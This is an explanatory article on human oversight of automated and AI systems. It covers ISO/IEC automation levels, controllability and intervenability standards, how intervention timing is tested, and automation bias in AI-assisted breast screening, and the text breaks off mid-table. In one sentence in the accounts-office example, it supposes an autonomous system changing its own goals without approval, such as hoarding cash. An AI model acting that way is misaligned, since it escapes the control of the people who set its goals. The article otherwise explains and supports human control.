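# Human oversight and control of AI systems at different levels of automation

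## Levels of automation and what each leaves to people

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that a person did or could do. It seldom removes people entirely. Someone still starts the system, sets its limits, reads its output, approves some of its actions or stands by in case it fails. How much people still do depends on the level of automation, meaning how much of a task the system does without a person. Human oversight means monitoring the system and being able to correct, override or stop it. Engineers designing aircraft and industrial plants had to decide what to leave to people long before AI, and the same question arises with software that reads X-rays, drives cars or operates a computer for someone.

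Much of the vocabulary comes from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. Under their joint standard 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a system is automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions. It is heteronomous if it operates under the constraint of outside intervention, control or oversight, and autonomous only if it can change its own domain of use or goal without any of these. A driverless taxi that can change neither is not autonomous in this sense, even if nobody supervises it, though it may be called autonomous in everyday speech.

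### The scale, followed through an accounts office

The standard's scale runs from no automation to full automation in six steps, with autonomy as a separate category above them. The description below is slightly shortened from ISO/IEC (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety.

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| No automation | The operator fully controls the system |
| Assistance | The system assists an operator |
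| Partial automation | Some sub-functions run fully automatically; an external agent keeps control of the system |
| Conditional automation | The system performs a specific task for a sustained time; an external agent stands ready to take over |
| High automation | The system performs parts of its mission without external intervention |
| Full automation | The system performs its entire mission without external intervention |
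| Autonomy | The system can change its operating domain or goals without external intervention, control or oversight |

Partial and high automation both concern parts of a job. Under partial automation, a person (or other "external agent") stays in charge of the whole job while parts of it run by themselves, whereas high automation needs nobody in charge of the automated parts while they run. The six driving levels of ISO/SAE (2021) use almost the same names.

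At a company that pays a few hundred supplier invoices a month without automation, a clerk opens each invoice, compares it with the order and the delivery note, and types the payment into the bank's website. She has to know the suppliers and the company's rules, and she has only her own work to check.

With assistance, software reads the invoice and fills in the form. The clerk still makes every payment, but she now also needs to know how the software goes wrong, such as by misplacing a decimal point or carrying over an old bank account from last year. She has to keep comparing the form with the invoice, which gets duller as the software improves.

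Under partial automation, the software matches the invoice, order and delivery note and queues the payment, and the clerk releases or refuses each one. Her job has changed from making payments to checking them. She must know that a match proves only that the three documents agree, not that anybody wanted the goods or that the account belongs to the supplier.

Conditional automation is the awkward level. Suppose the software pays any invoice under €5,000 from a known supplier and passes the rest to a clerk. She no longer follows the ordinary cases, but she must know where the boundary lies, be ready for the cases beyond it, and reconstruct them from the file because she has not seen them develop. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a preprint that applies the levels of driving automation to company software, requires enough capacity behind the system at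 this level to handle the flow of cases it passes on. If a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices and two hundred of them reach the clerk in one morning, she won't have time to handle them all, even though she is formally ready to take over.

At high automation, the software handles all domestic invoices, including exceptions, and people handle only the foreign ones. Nobody stands by to take over domestic payments, so no handover will alert people to trouble. They have to notice it by watching totals, checking samples and listening to suppliers' complaints. They can then lower a limit, suspend a supplier or try to recover the money. The preprint allows high-stakes actions at its corresponding level only within a bounded domain and only if they respect a rule of reversibility. Payments have difficulty meeting that condition because money sent to a fraudster may be gone within the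 hour.

Full automation extends this to every invoice. People set budgets, read audits and answer for the result, and someone should still know how to pay suppliers by hand when the system is down. An autonomous system, which an accounts department is unlikely to want, could also change its own goals without human approval, for instance by hoarding cash instead of paying on time.

### Where the person stands, and what they can do from there

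*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines a human in the loop as a person who influences most or all of a system's decisions for as long as it operates. A human on the loop supervises the system, but it can usually keep working without them. A clerk who releases each payment is in the loop. If the payments go out automatically while she watches the list and can put them on hold, she is on the loop. A person who rarely or never looks is out of the loop.

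Usage varies, though. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, has a separate category called "human control" for applications that only assist and cannot start anything further until a user confirms it. The clerk who releases each payment would arguably belong there, and the guideline uses "human in the loop" for a different level. So promising that a system keeps "a human in the loop" conveys little without specifying who decides what. The guideline asks for an explanation of what the chosen level means in practice, why it suits the application, and how people can intervene.

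Intervening means acting on a running system to change what it does. The clerk intervenes when she lowers the €5,000 limit to €1,000 in the middle of a payment run. Overriding is narrower, since it replaces the system's output or action with one's own. She overrides the software when she pays an invoice it has rejected. Stopping ends the run. She needs a better answer to override a decision, but only a suspicion that something is wrong and a working button to stop the run.

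ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023), a draft specification, defines what controlling a system involves. A control point is a part of the system's interface where control can be applied, such as a switch or a function. A controller, human or otherwise, engages control by taking over a set of control points and disengages by releasing them. A transfer of control is the handover from one controller to another. The purpose of control is to reach or keep a safe state, one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. The draft sensibly counts uncertain states as unsafe. If a clerk halts a payment run halfway and nobody can tell which payments have gone out, the system is still in an unsafe state even though it has stopped.

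The draft also borrows an engineering definition of control that includes comparing actual output with expected output. A person who doesn't know what the system should be doing therefore cannot control it in this sense, even if she has the means to operate it. The ISO quality model for AI separately covers whether a person can act in time, which it calls user controllability for the user and intervenability for the operator.

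### Ten levels and four functions

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels of automation in 1978, while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated them in 2000, and the textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) summarises that version. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers all the options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a set time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first and then informs the person (7), informs them if they ask (8), informs them only if it decides to (9), or ignores them (10).

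The step from level 5 to level 6 is important because it reverses what happens when nobody responds. If the clerk goes home ill before the payment run is due, no supplier gets paid at level 5, but at level 6 all of them do, including the fraudulent one. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told. The ISO/IEC scale has no separate levels for either distinction, so two systems at the same level on that scale can leave people with quite different degrees of control or information.

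Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added a refinement that matters more than the numbering. "How automated is it?" has no single answer, because a task contains four functions, and a designer can automate each of them to a different degree. The functions follow a simple model of how a person handles information. Hornbæk and colleagues illustrate them as follows:

- Acquiring information: a system turns a radar sensor towards a detected target, or sorts incoming data by priority.
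- Analysing it: a system predicts the output of an industrial plant from past sensor readings, or combines several inputs into one display.
- Deciding: a system plans a route around bad weather or supports a medical diagnosis.
- Acting: a system carries out the chosen action, partly or fully.

Analysis and decision are easy to confuse. The textbook distinguishes them by the assumptions about costs and values, stated or not, that a decision contains. Software that estimates when an invoice falls due is analysing, but software that pays it early to win a discount is deciding, because it assumes the discount is worth more to the company than holding on to the cash. The same ten levels can be used to grade decisions. A cockpit system that recommends a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground, and lets the pilot ignore it, is at level 4. One that takes control if the pilot fails to act is somewhere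 between levels 5 and 8, depending on how long it waits and what information it gives the pilot.

A person can make the decision and still depend on the machine for all the information behind it. The clerk may approve each payment herself, but if the scanner dropped the second page of an invoice, the case on her screen will still look complete and consistent. An organisation that reports "a person makes the final decision" has described only one of the four functions. Under the framework, designers judge each choice first by its effect on human performance, then by the reliability of the automation and the severity of bad outcomes.

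### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic argument about that effect in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator whatever was too difficult or too expensive to hand to a machine. As Hornbæk and colleagues put it, the operator's role grows more critical as automation approaches its maximum, since errors may go unchecked until a person steps in. Automation also takes away the routine cases on which people would have learned to handle the process. The interventions that remain are therefore the hardest ones, and they fall to people who have had the least recent practice and have not been following events.

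In the accounts office, this takes a couple of years to show. A clerk who processed every invoice knew that one supplier always billed at the end of the month and another never rounded its prices, so a mid-month bill from the first or a rounded price from the second would have seemed odd to her. Her successor sees only the dozen unusual invoices that the software could not classify, and has no experience with normal ones to compare them with.

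This is an argument rather than a measured result, and it holds only if the remaining cases are both hard and rare. Anybody can deal with the remaining invoices if all they lack is an order number, and people keep their skill if the office has them process a share of ordinary invoices by hand, though managers will notice the cost. Still, the argument has lasted, and Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, lists loss of manual skill, reduced awareness of the situation and the "out-of-the-loop" problem among the difficulties that AI may share with older automation.

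Human intervention can also make things worse. The ISO/IEC safety report gives the example of a driver who does not know that there is black ice on the road, cannot see why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over. According to the report, a human supervisor can reduce risk, but sometimes not by enough, and can introduce new risks. One aid it describes is a second system that shows the supervisor the simulated outcomes of different decisions before they act. This helps the supervisor understand the situation, but it gives them little practice and takes time that a driver on ice may not have.

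### One dimension or two

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects the trade-off that all these ladders seem to imply, in which more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats the two as separate dimensions, so a design can be high on both. A surgical robot, for example, is heavily automated and lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. A bicycle combines high control with low automation, and a mousetrap has little of either. Shneiderman admits that his own writings had repeated the one-dimensional picture. He also quotes a remark made in 2000 by Sheridan, who co-invented the levels, that they "have been taken more seriously than were expected".

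In Shneiderman's account, less human control is sometimes better. He places airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers in the corner with high automation and low control because people have no time to intervene, and he calls for very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use for such systems. He also warns of excessive human control. Aircraft interlocks guard against it by keeping pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

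The objection is conceptual and is supported by examples, not by a test of one scheme against the other, but its main point looks right. Two payment systems can both be highly automated, yet one holds every transfer for a day and lets the clerk cancel it, while the other pays at once. The clerk has much more control over the first system, even though the level of automation is the same. Standards writers have nearly conceded this. The safety report lists the level of automation and the restriction of the user's control options as two aspects of one topic, and the ISO/IEC draft on controllability treats the degree of external control as a separate characteristic that can apply to systems at various levels of automation.

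Levels of automation can still be useful if they describe who does what instead of measuring human control. A payments clerk needs to know whether she must release each payment, stand by for some of them, or look at the totals on Friday, and she can't learn that from a score for "human control". Levels also give designers something to compare. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), which deals with machinery that people and software control together, defines each level by the set of actions open to the automation, so that engineers can compare the variants within one formal model. Neither use requires human control to fall as automation rises.

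Human control does sometimes fall as automation rises, and Shneiderman's framework can make that too easy to forget. A clerk can keep full control over the rules and limits of a system that pays four thousand invoices a month, and she can cancel any one payment, but she cannot consider them all. Her control over single payments then depends on how quickly she notices a bad one and how long she can still cancel it. If the company drops its one-day hold on payments because suppliers want their money sooner, the level of automation stays the same, but she loses most of her chances to intervene.

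## How the ISO quality model measures the ability to intervene

A payments clerk's ability to cancel a bad transfer depends partly on her and partly on the software she uses. ISO and IEC treat the software's contribution as a quality of the product, like speed or reliability. Their quality model for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, belongs to a family of software quality standards called SQuaRE. It is a structured checklist that divides quality into characteristics, such as security, and those into sub-characteristics, so that buyers can write down their requirements and notice any they have missed.

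The edition now in force, ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), extends the general software model, ISO/IEC 25010. It does so because AI systems can replace human decisions, work from noisy or incomplete data and change during operation, and those that use machine learning do not usually give correct results in every circumstance. If developers can't remove all the errors before release, somebody has to be able to deal with them afterwards. *Extensions of ISO/IEC 25000 Quality Models to the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (Natale, 2022) lists five additions to the product model. Three of them (functional adaptability, robustness and transparency) describe how the system behaves and what people can learn about it. The other two, user controllability and intervenability, concern people's ability to step in.

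### User controllability and intervenability

User controllability is the degree to which a user can "appropriately intervene" in the system's functioning "in a timely manner". Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene in a timely manner "to prevent harm or hazard". The definitions are worded similarly but differ in who intervenes and why.

A clerk who moves an urgent supplier to the front of the payment queue is using the software's controllability, even though there is no harm to prevent. Intervenability applies only to harm, and it is for whoever is responsible for running the system, such as the company's IT manager. A product can have one quality without the other. Suppose the clerk can hold any payment on her screen, but the manager cannot cut the connection to the bank until the night's run has finished. This works for the clerk on a normal day, but if a thief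 with a stolen password starts creating hundreds of payments, she has to hold them one at a time. Now suppose the manager can cut the connection within seconds, but the clerk cannot hold a single payment. If she spots one wrong account number, she has to telephone him and ask him to stop everything.

The word "appropriately" weakens the first definition because the standard does not define it. It presumably excludes interventions that make matters worse or exceed the user's role, but an evaluator has to decide what counts as appropriate for each product. "Harm or hazard" is easier to test, but it is stricter than it looks because a hazard is a possible source of harm and so exists before any harm occurs. Cancelling the fraudulent payment before the money leaves would prevent the harm, but the hazard would be prevented only if the payment never entered the queue.

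The explanatory clause on user controllability is looser than the definition because it allows "a human or another external agent" to intervene, and that agent could be another program. A supplier might claim user controllability because a monitoring program can halt the payments, even if no clerk can. Buyers who want a person to be able to halt them should say so in the requirement.

### What the draft second edition changes

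ISO and IEC are revising the standard. The draft second edition, *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), keeps both definitions word for word but rearranges some of the headings around them.

| | 2023 edition (published) | 2025 draft (not yet a standard) |
|---|---|---|
| User controllability | Under usability | Under interaction capability |
| Intervenability | Under security | Under security |
| Accountability | Under security | Under security |
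| Safety | No characteristic of that name | A separate characteristic |

User controllability now falls under interaction capability, but its place in the model has hardly changed, because interaction capability is just the name that the 2023 revision of the general software model gave to usability. The draft also takes four terms from the ISO/IEC work on controllability: control, controller, control point and engagement of control. It does not define a safe state, the condition an operator tries to reach by intervening.

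National standards bodies voted on the draft of ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems* between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026. In June 2026 its catalogue entry still listed it at stage 40.60, the close of voting. It may have advanced since then, because arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a reference page by a software architecture project, labels it a final draft. Until ISO publishes it, the text can change and nobody may cite it as an international standard. The draft also still needs editing, since its definition of "control" includes a note about social sustainability, evidently pasted from the entry above. Meanwhile, the 2023 edition remains current. ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024) is the same text as the 2023 edition, which the European standards body CEN adopted unchanged.

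### Whether intervenability belongs under security

In arc42's summary of the characteristics, security means protecting information and data so that people and other systems get only the access they are authorised to have. Safety means avoiding harm to people, business, software, property or the environment. Intervenability exists "to prevent harm or hazard", so by these descriptions it belongs under safety.

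The 2023 edition could not list intervenability under safety because safety was not one of its eight characteristics. Natale reports that the committee was dealing with safety in other standards. That reason does not apply to the draft, which has a safety characteristic that includes "fail safe" and "hazard warning", both closely related to intervenability. A fail-safe product puts itself into a safe condition when something breaks, and a hazard warning is a notice that something is about to go wrong. Intervenability covers the case in which a person has to act on the warning because the product has not protected itself. arc42 cross-refers its entry on intervenability to fail-safe, but the draft keeps the two under different headings. The foreword's list of main changes does not explain why intervenability was not moved.

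Intervenability would be better placed under safety, with the authorisation of operators left under security. Security matters because anyone who can halt a company's payments can do so to harm it, so the software has to check who is pressing the stop button. An attack is also one of the more likely reasons for an operator to need the button. But these arguments concern who may intervene and what prompts the intervention, not whether the payments stop before the money has gone. A security team that tests passwords and permissions could easily never check that. Until the model changes, a company can get the same effect by having its safety staff test intervenability, whatever heading it falls under.

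Accountability, which is on the same list, covers only whether an action can be traced to the person or program that took it, as these standards define it. A system can easily score well on accountability and badly on intervenability. For example, the log may accurately record that the clerk released a payment even if she had only four seconds to look at it.

### Two conditions for control

The quality model refers readers to the ISO/IEC controllability specification, TS 8200, for how to build a system in which people can intervene, rather than explaining this itself. ISO and IEC published the final version of TS 8200 in April 2024. Under TS 8200, a system is controllable if it represents its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and if it accepts and carries out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

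Payment software does not meet the condition about state if its screen reads "processing" throughout a run, even if it has a good stop button. It does not meet the condition about instructions if it lists every payment but queues the clerk's stop command behind two hundred of them.

A controller can learn the state of a system by requesting values from it, receiving a signal from it, or watching what it physically does. The method matters to a clerk who oversees a payment run alongside other work, because she has to suspect a problem before she requests values, whereas a signal reaches her unprompted. A factory worker may hear a machine straining, but the clerk has no physical signs of a problem to observe.

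The specification also recommends that designers choose states that are meaningful to the business, last long enough for someone to test them or act in them, and are visible to qualified people. Payment software might distinguish "queued", "approved", "sent" and "settled". If a payment is in the "approved" state for only half a second, nobody can intervene there, even though the manual lists the state. According to the specification, developers cannot determine everything a deep learning model might output, so there may always be states that nobody has identified and that nobody can plan a way out of.

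### Safe, unsafe and out of control

The ISO/IEC specification makes the useful point that whether a system is in a safe state is separate from whether it is working as specified. For example, payment software that pays a fraudster because the invoice, order and delivery note all match is in an unsafe state, but it is operating as specified. It will not show an error message, because it has followed its own rules.

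The specification's example of the reverse is less convincing. An AI system in a bank blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant won't repay. According to the specification, the system has failed but has not entered an unsafe state. Yet a safe state is by definition one without "unwanted consequences", and the applicant surely did not want to lose the loan. The example works only if the bank's wishes are the only ones that count. Somebody has to decide whose losses make a state unsafe before anybody can test whether an operator can bring a system back to a safe one.

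An out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for feasible control instructions or cannot execute them. The listed causes include a broken connection, a defect, a shortage of computing resources and security problems. A system in this state can still produce correct results. For example, if the link between the clerk's screen and the payment server fails, the server may go on paying genuine invoices correctly, and nobody will find out that it is out of control until the clerk tries to stop a payment.

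Getting out of an unsafe state may take time even when the system carries out the command. The specification describes a period of adaptation, in which the surroundings react to a change and the system adjusts, as when a vehicle speeds up and has to correct for the greater air resistance. The change may also fail. The system can then return to its original state and try again, but this is reassuring only if the original state was safe. Some side effects are also irreversible. The specification mentions materials processing and manufacturing, where, for example, workers cannot make a cut sheet of steel whole again. A payment to a thief is often irreversible too.

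Design can remove some of these problems. The specification defines an atomic operation as one that is guaranteed to be either performed or not performed. If each payment is atomic and a clerk halts a run halfway, every payment will either have gone through or not, and she can see which.

### Taking control and paying for it

The span of control is the set of control points that a controller uses for one purpose. The clerk needs only the hold button on a payment to stop that payment if it is fraudulent, but to stop a thief who has got into the system, the IT manager needs the bank connection, the user accounts and perhaps the payment limit. If he has only some of these, he can fail even if he does everything right. Under the ISO/IEC specification, control is effective only if it uses the correct span, works as intended and has acceptable side effects.

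The specification also allows controllers to use ordinary functions as control points. For example, a clerk can stop a run by setting the payment limit to zero. Such improvised controls are useful, but they tend to have untested side effects. Setting the limit to zero may hold the fraudulent payment but also reject next month's rent.

Transferring control changes only who holds the control points. When payment software hands a doubtful batch to a clerk, what happens to the payments doesn't change until she gives an instruction. An alert that reads "control transferred" can therefore make a situation look handled when the only change is who is responsible for it.

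The specification defines the cost of control as the resources spent (time, energy, material and so on) and the effects on everything outside the system. Transferring control also has a cost. Ideally, a transfer takes reasonable time and effort and interrupts the system and the controller as little as possible, but the software may have no confirmation that the clerk has accepted the batch, and she may not know whether it has stopped working on it. If each halt delays forty honest suppliers and brings forty telephone calls the next morning, she will also hesitate to halt a run on suspicion alone. This is an inference from the definition, not something ISO measured, but people are probably more likely to stop and restart a run if the designer has made it easy.

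### The button and what lies behind it

According to the ISO/IEC specification, user controllability in the quality model is mainly about the interface that enables control, while controllability in the specification is more about the functions that make control possible. The stop button on the clerk's screen belongs to the interface. The functions include the code that can halt a run between two payments, the instruction that recalls a payment from the bank, and the record of payments already sent. A developer can add a button in an afternoon, but if the software sends all its payments to the bank as one file, the button cannot stop any of them once the file has gone.

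This is a difference of emphasis, not a gap in the quality model. A user whose button does not work cannot intervene in a timely manner, so the product would fail the quality model's own definition. The contrast applies even less to intervenability. A draft of the first edition, ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2022), describes the key to intervenability as observing the state of a system and moving it from an unsafe state to a safe one, which almost exactly matches the specification's two conditions. Operability is how easy a system is to operate and control, so a payment system with a pleasant screen can be operable even if its users have no way to recall a payment. The draft calls intervenability "more fundamental" than operability.

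The specification accepts any authorised external agent as a controller. It treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI work and one that makes control possible, and counts the second as an external agent. A built-in module that blocks any payment over €5,000 could therefore control the payment software without any human taking part. The specification accordingly calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which does not imply that every controllable system has human oversight.

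It also claims that controllability is important "no matter the automation level", so that an external agent can make sure that a system behaves as expected. At low levels of automation, the claim is true but easy to satisfy. If software only fills in a payment form, the clerk can delete the entries and type them herself. At higher levels, the system's controls become the only way to affect a payment before it is sent, and an operator can't process four thousand invoices by hand instead. Even with full automation, it can still be possible for someone to intervene. The claim fails for single actions that happen too fast for anyone to intervene, such as the firing of an airbag. People can control such a system only over its lifetime, by changing its settings, recalling it or choosing to switch it off.

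### "In a timely manner" as an inequality

Both definitions in the quality model depend on the phrase "in a timely manner", and neither attaches a number to it. One way to make it testable is to write it as an inequality. This is an interpretation and not part of any ISO text:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time to reach a safe state < time to harm

The time to notice and the time to harm both run from when the problem starts, and each of the other steps begins when the previous one ends. Suppose payment software puts a fraudulent invoice in the queue and the money leaves after 60 seconds. The clerk notices the payment after 20 seconds, takes 30 to decide that it is wrong and 5 to press "stop", and the software needs another 10 to withdraw it. That makes 65 seconds, so the money has already gone, even though the stop button works and the clerk made the right decision. The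 figures are invented, but they show which improvements would help.

| Change | Notice | Decide | Act | Reach safe state | Total | Before 60 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 65 | No |
| A button that takes no time to press | 20 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 60 | No |
| An alert 10 seconds earlier | 10 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 55 | Yes |
| A clear reason shown with the payment | 20 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 50 | Yes |

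An earlier alert would let the clerk stop this payment in time, as would a hold of two minutes instead of one. Even a perfect button would not be enough, because pressing it was not the slow part. The longer hold changes the right-hand side of the inequality, so nobody has to act faster. An earlier alert would probably raise more false alarms, because the software has less evidence at 10 seconds than at 20, and a clerk who has dismissed thirty false alarms this week may take longer over the next alert.

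Of the specification's two conditions, how well the system shows its state affects the time to notice and the time to decide, while how well it carries out instructions affects the time to act and the time to reach a safe state. In this example, a supplier's demonstration of the stop button alone covers 15 of the total 65 seconds.

A single figure also doesn't show how much people vary. Suppose the total is normally distributed, with an average of 55 seconds and a standard deviation of 10. About three attempts in ten would take longer than 60 seconds. For 99 attempts in 100 to succeed with the same standard deviation, the average would have to fall to about 37 seconds. A requirement that reads "the operator can intervene within 60 seconds" should therefore also state what share of attempts must meet that limit.

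The inequality is necessary for a successful intervention but does not guarantee one, because the clerk might stop the wrong payment in 40 seconds. The inequality also has to refer to a particular harm. If a thief has queued fifty payments a minute apart, a clerk who needs 65 seconds is too late to stop the first but can still prevent the other forty-nine by stopping the whole run. User controllability may involve no harm that sets a time limit, as when the clerk wants to move a supplier up the queue. The limit then has to come from what she is trying to do.

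### How to test it

ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (TS 25058, 2024), the companion document on evaluation, describes how to test user controllability. Testers should prepare a running system with its control functions built in, test items written for those functions, and tools that can issue instructions, observe the response and calculate measures such as delay. They should test every required control function, useful combinations of functions, and related steps, such as taking over control, giving it up and handling uncertainty during a transfer.

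For each function, testers can check the following:

- Correctness: the system does what it should when it receives a correct instruction, and stays in its current state when it receives an incorrect one.
- Duration: how long the function takes, in whole or in part.
- Reliability: whether the function behaves consistently when other things fail. Testers can introduce faults on purpose to find out.
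- Number of operations: how many steps the controller must carry out before the process is complete.

These are sensible checks, and a company could run all of them on payment software within a few days. The rule on incorrect instructions needs some care, however, because software can pass the test by carrying on as before. If the clerk tries to cancel fraudulent payment 4471 but types 4417, the payment still goes out. A better design would at least show her quickly that the cancellation has not worked.

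The guidance sets no thresholds because suitable ones vary by system. It lets the parties choose a subset of the checks, although it recommends measuring the important durations for systems in risky environments. Two suppliers can therefore both report that they evaluated user controllability according to ISO guidance, even if one measured response times under faults and the other only confirmed that the button works. A buyer has to ask which checks they ran and what the results were. ISO and IEC plan to replace the guidance with *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*, which is to contain a set of quality measures, but that project was still at an early stage in June 2026.

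The larger difficulty is that the duration of a control function excludes the time spent noticing and deciding. It covers only taking control, giving the instruction and waiting for the result. In the payment example, that is at most the last 15 seconds, or nearer 10 if a testing tool issues the instruction instead of a clerk. Noticing and deciding take 50 seconds, and no check on the list covers them.

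The learnability clause in the same guidance suggests measuring how long a user has to think to understand a model's output, and what share of users finish a task in the expected time. It warns that the results depend on who the users are, because people with technical experience learn faster, and it calls for a diverse group. Testers could use the same methods to measure whether people can intervene in time when a payment is going wrong.

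### What a product score leaves out

Testing the product alone can show that intervention is impossible. If the software needs 70 seconds to withdraw a payment that leaves after 60, training operators won't help, and a company can discover this before buying the software. A good result is much less informative, because it shows only that a person who notices the problem, understands it and is free to act would have the means to intervene.

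Two companies could buy the same payment software, with the same score for the ability to intervene. In one, the clerk watches a single payment run, has dealt with the suppliers for years and may stop any payment she doesn't like. In the other, the clerk is new, answers the telephone during the run and needs a manager's approval to hold a payment over €1,000. The software responds to the stop button equally fast in both offices, but if the second clerk's manager is at lunch, it may be an hour before anyone presses it. The score doesn't reflect this difference, or whether a clerk who once stopped a genuine payment was thanked or told off for it.

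The quality model has two parts, product quality and quality in use. Such differences belong under quality in use, which covers what happens when people use a system in its actual surroundings. The 2022 ISO/IEC draft listed the definition of intervenability under quality in use but explained the idea under product quality. The 2023 edition moved the definition to product quality as well. That made the standard tidier, but the earlier placement had some merit, because whether an operator can prevent harm in time also depends on the operator.

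A company can measure that part itself by planting a false invoice without telling the clerks and timing how long it takes until the payment is safely withdrawn. It should repeat the test on busy and quiet days, and again when the staff or the software changes. Because the result will apply only to that office, it can help the company decide how long to hold a payment but is a poor basis for comparing products.

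## Breast screening, where AI advises and a doctor decides

Breast screening programmes invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every year or two. Radiologists examine the images and recall a woman for further tests if they see something suspicious. Software can now mark suspicious areas or give the whole image a risk score, but a radiologist still decides whether to recall the woman. This counts as assistance on the ISO/IEC scale. The radiologist can easily override the software by writing a different answer, and nothing irreversible happens in the next 60 seconds. The product would pass almost any test of user controllability, but radiologists may not override it when they should.

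### Following a wrong mark and missing an absent one

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system over other available evidence, either by following its suggestions or by missing what it fails to flag. A radiologist makes an error of commission if the software marks a harmless cyst and she recalls the patient even though the image gave her good reason not to. She makes an error of omission if the software marks nothing and she misses a tumour she would have seen on her own. A wrong mark gives her something to check, but when there is no mark, she has to search the whole image as if the software weren't there.

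Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They showed the radiologists a suggested rating for each image that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next forty were deliberately wrong.

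| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced radiologist therefore rated only two or three of the twelve images correctly, while a very experienced radiologist rated five or six correctly. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

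Every image came with a suggestion, so the table compares good advice with bad advice and does not show how the same people would have done without advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a product in use. A wrong rating is not always a wrong decision about the woman, because the two lowest categories both mean that the image shows nothing worrying.

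Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied real mistakes made by a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median experience of 14 years, read 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The researchers chose the set to include 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 images that it had wrongly flagged. On the cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

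On the false alarms, the readers' specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false finding without AI. Only two did so with AI, even though the software had placed three marks on the image. Those marks had scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and such low scores may have reassured the readers.

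The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers that the software had missed, the readers fixated on 0.44 points a second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as attributing this to "reduced search effort". Less searching may partly explain the missed cancers, but a 6% drop in fixations looks small beside a loss of almost half the detections. Some readers probably looked straight at the tumour and decided it was nothing because the software had not marked it. Everybody read with AI in the second round, and in that round they called fewer images suspicious among both the missed cancers and the false alarms, so some of the change may be a general shift between the rounds towards recalling fewer women. The study was also small, and its readers had little experience with AI.

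Experience seems to protect doctors better against AI's false alarms than against its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some with false AI findings. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false findings unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Long experience protected the NHS readers far less against the software's misses. These are small studies of different tasks, so the pattern is only a plausible guess.

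### What happened in Swedish screening

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but many countries have too few radiologists. A large Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could help decide when one radiologist is enough. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

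In the AI group, the software gave each image a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or higher. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they had to turn on the marks and were told to do so only at the end of the reading. The software also flagged roughly the top 1% of images as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were told to recall the women with these images unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

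The software did a little more than advise, because its score determined how many radiologists would look at each woman's image. A radiologist still decided whether to recall her. A single reader who doubted a low score could refer the case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists looked at it together. The software failed to analyse 342 images, which went to standard double reading. This is a sensible fallback, but a hospital can rely on it only while it still has enough radiologists.

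*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The table combines results from both papers with the counts in Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

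| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
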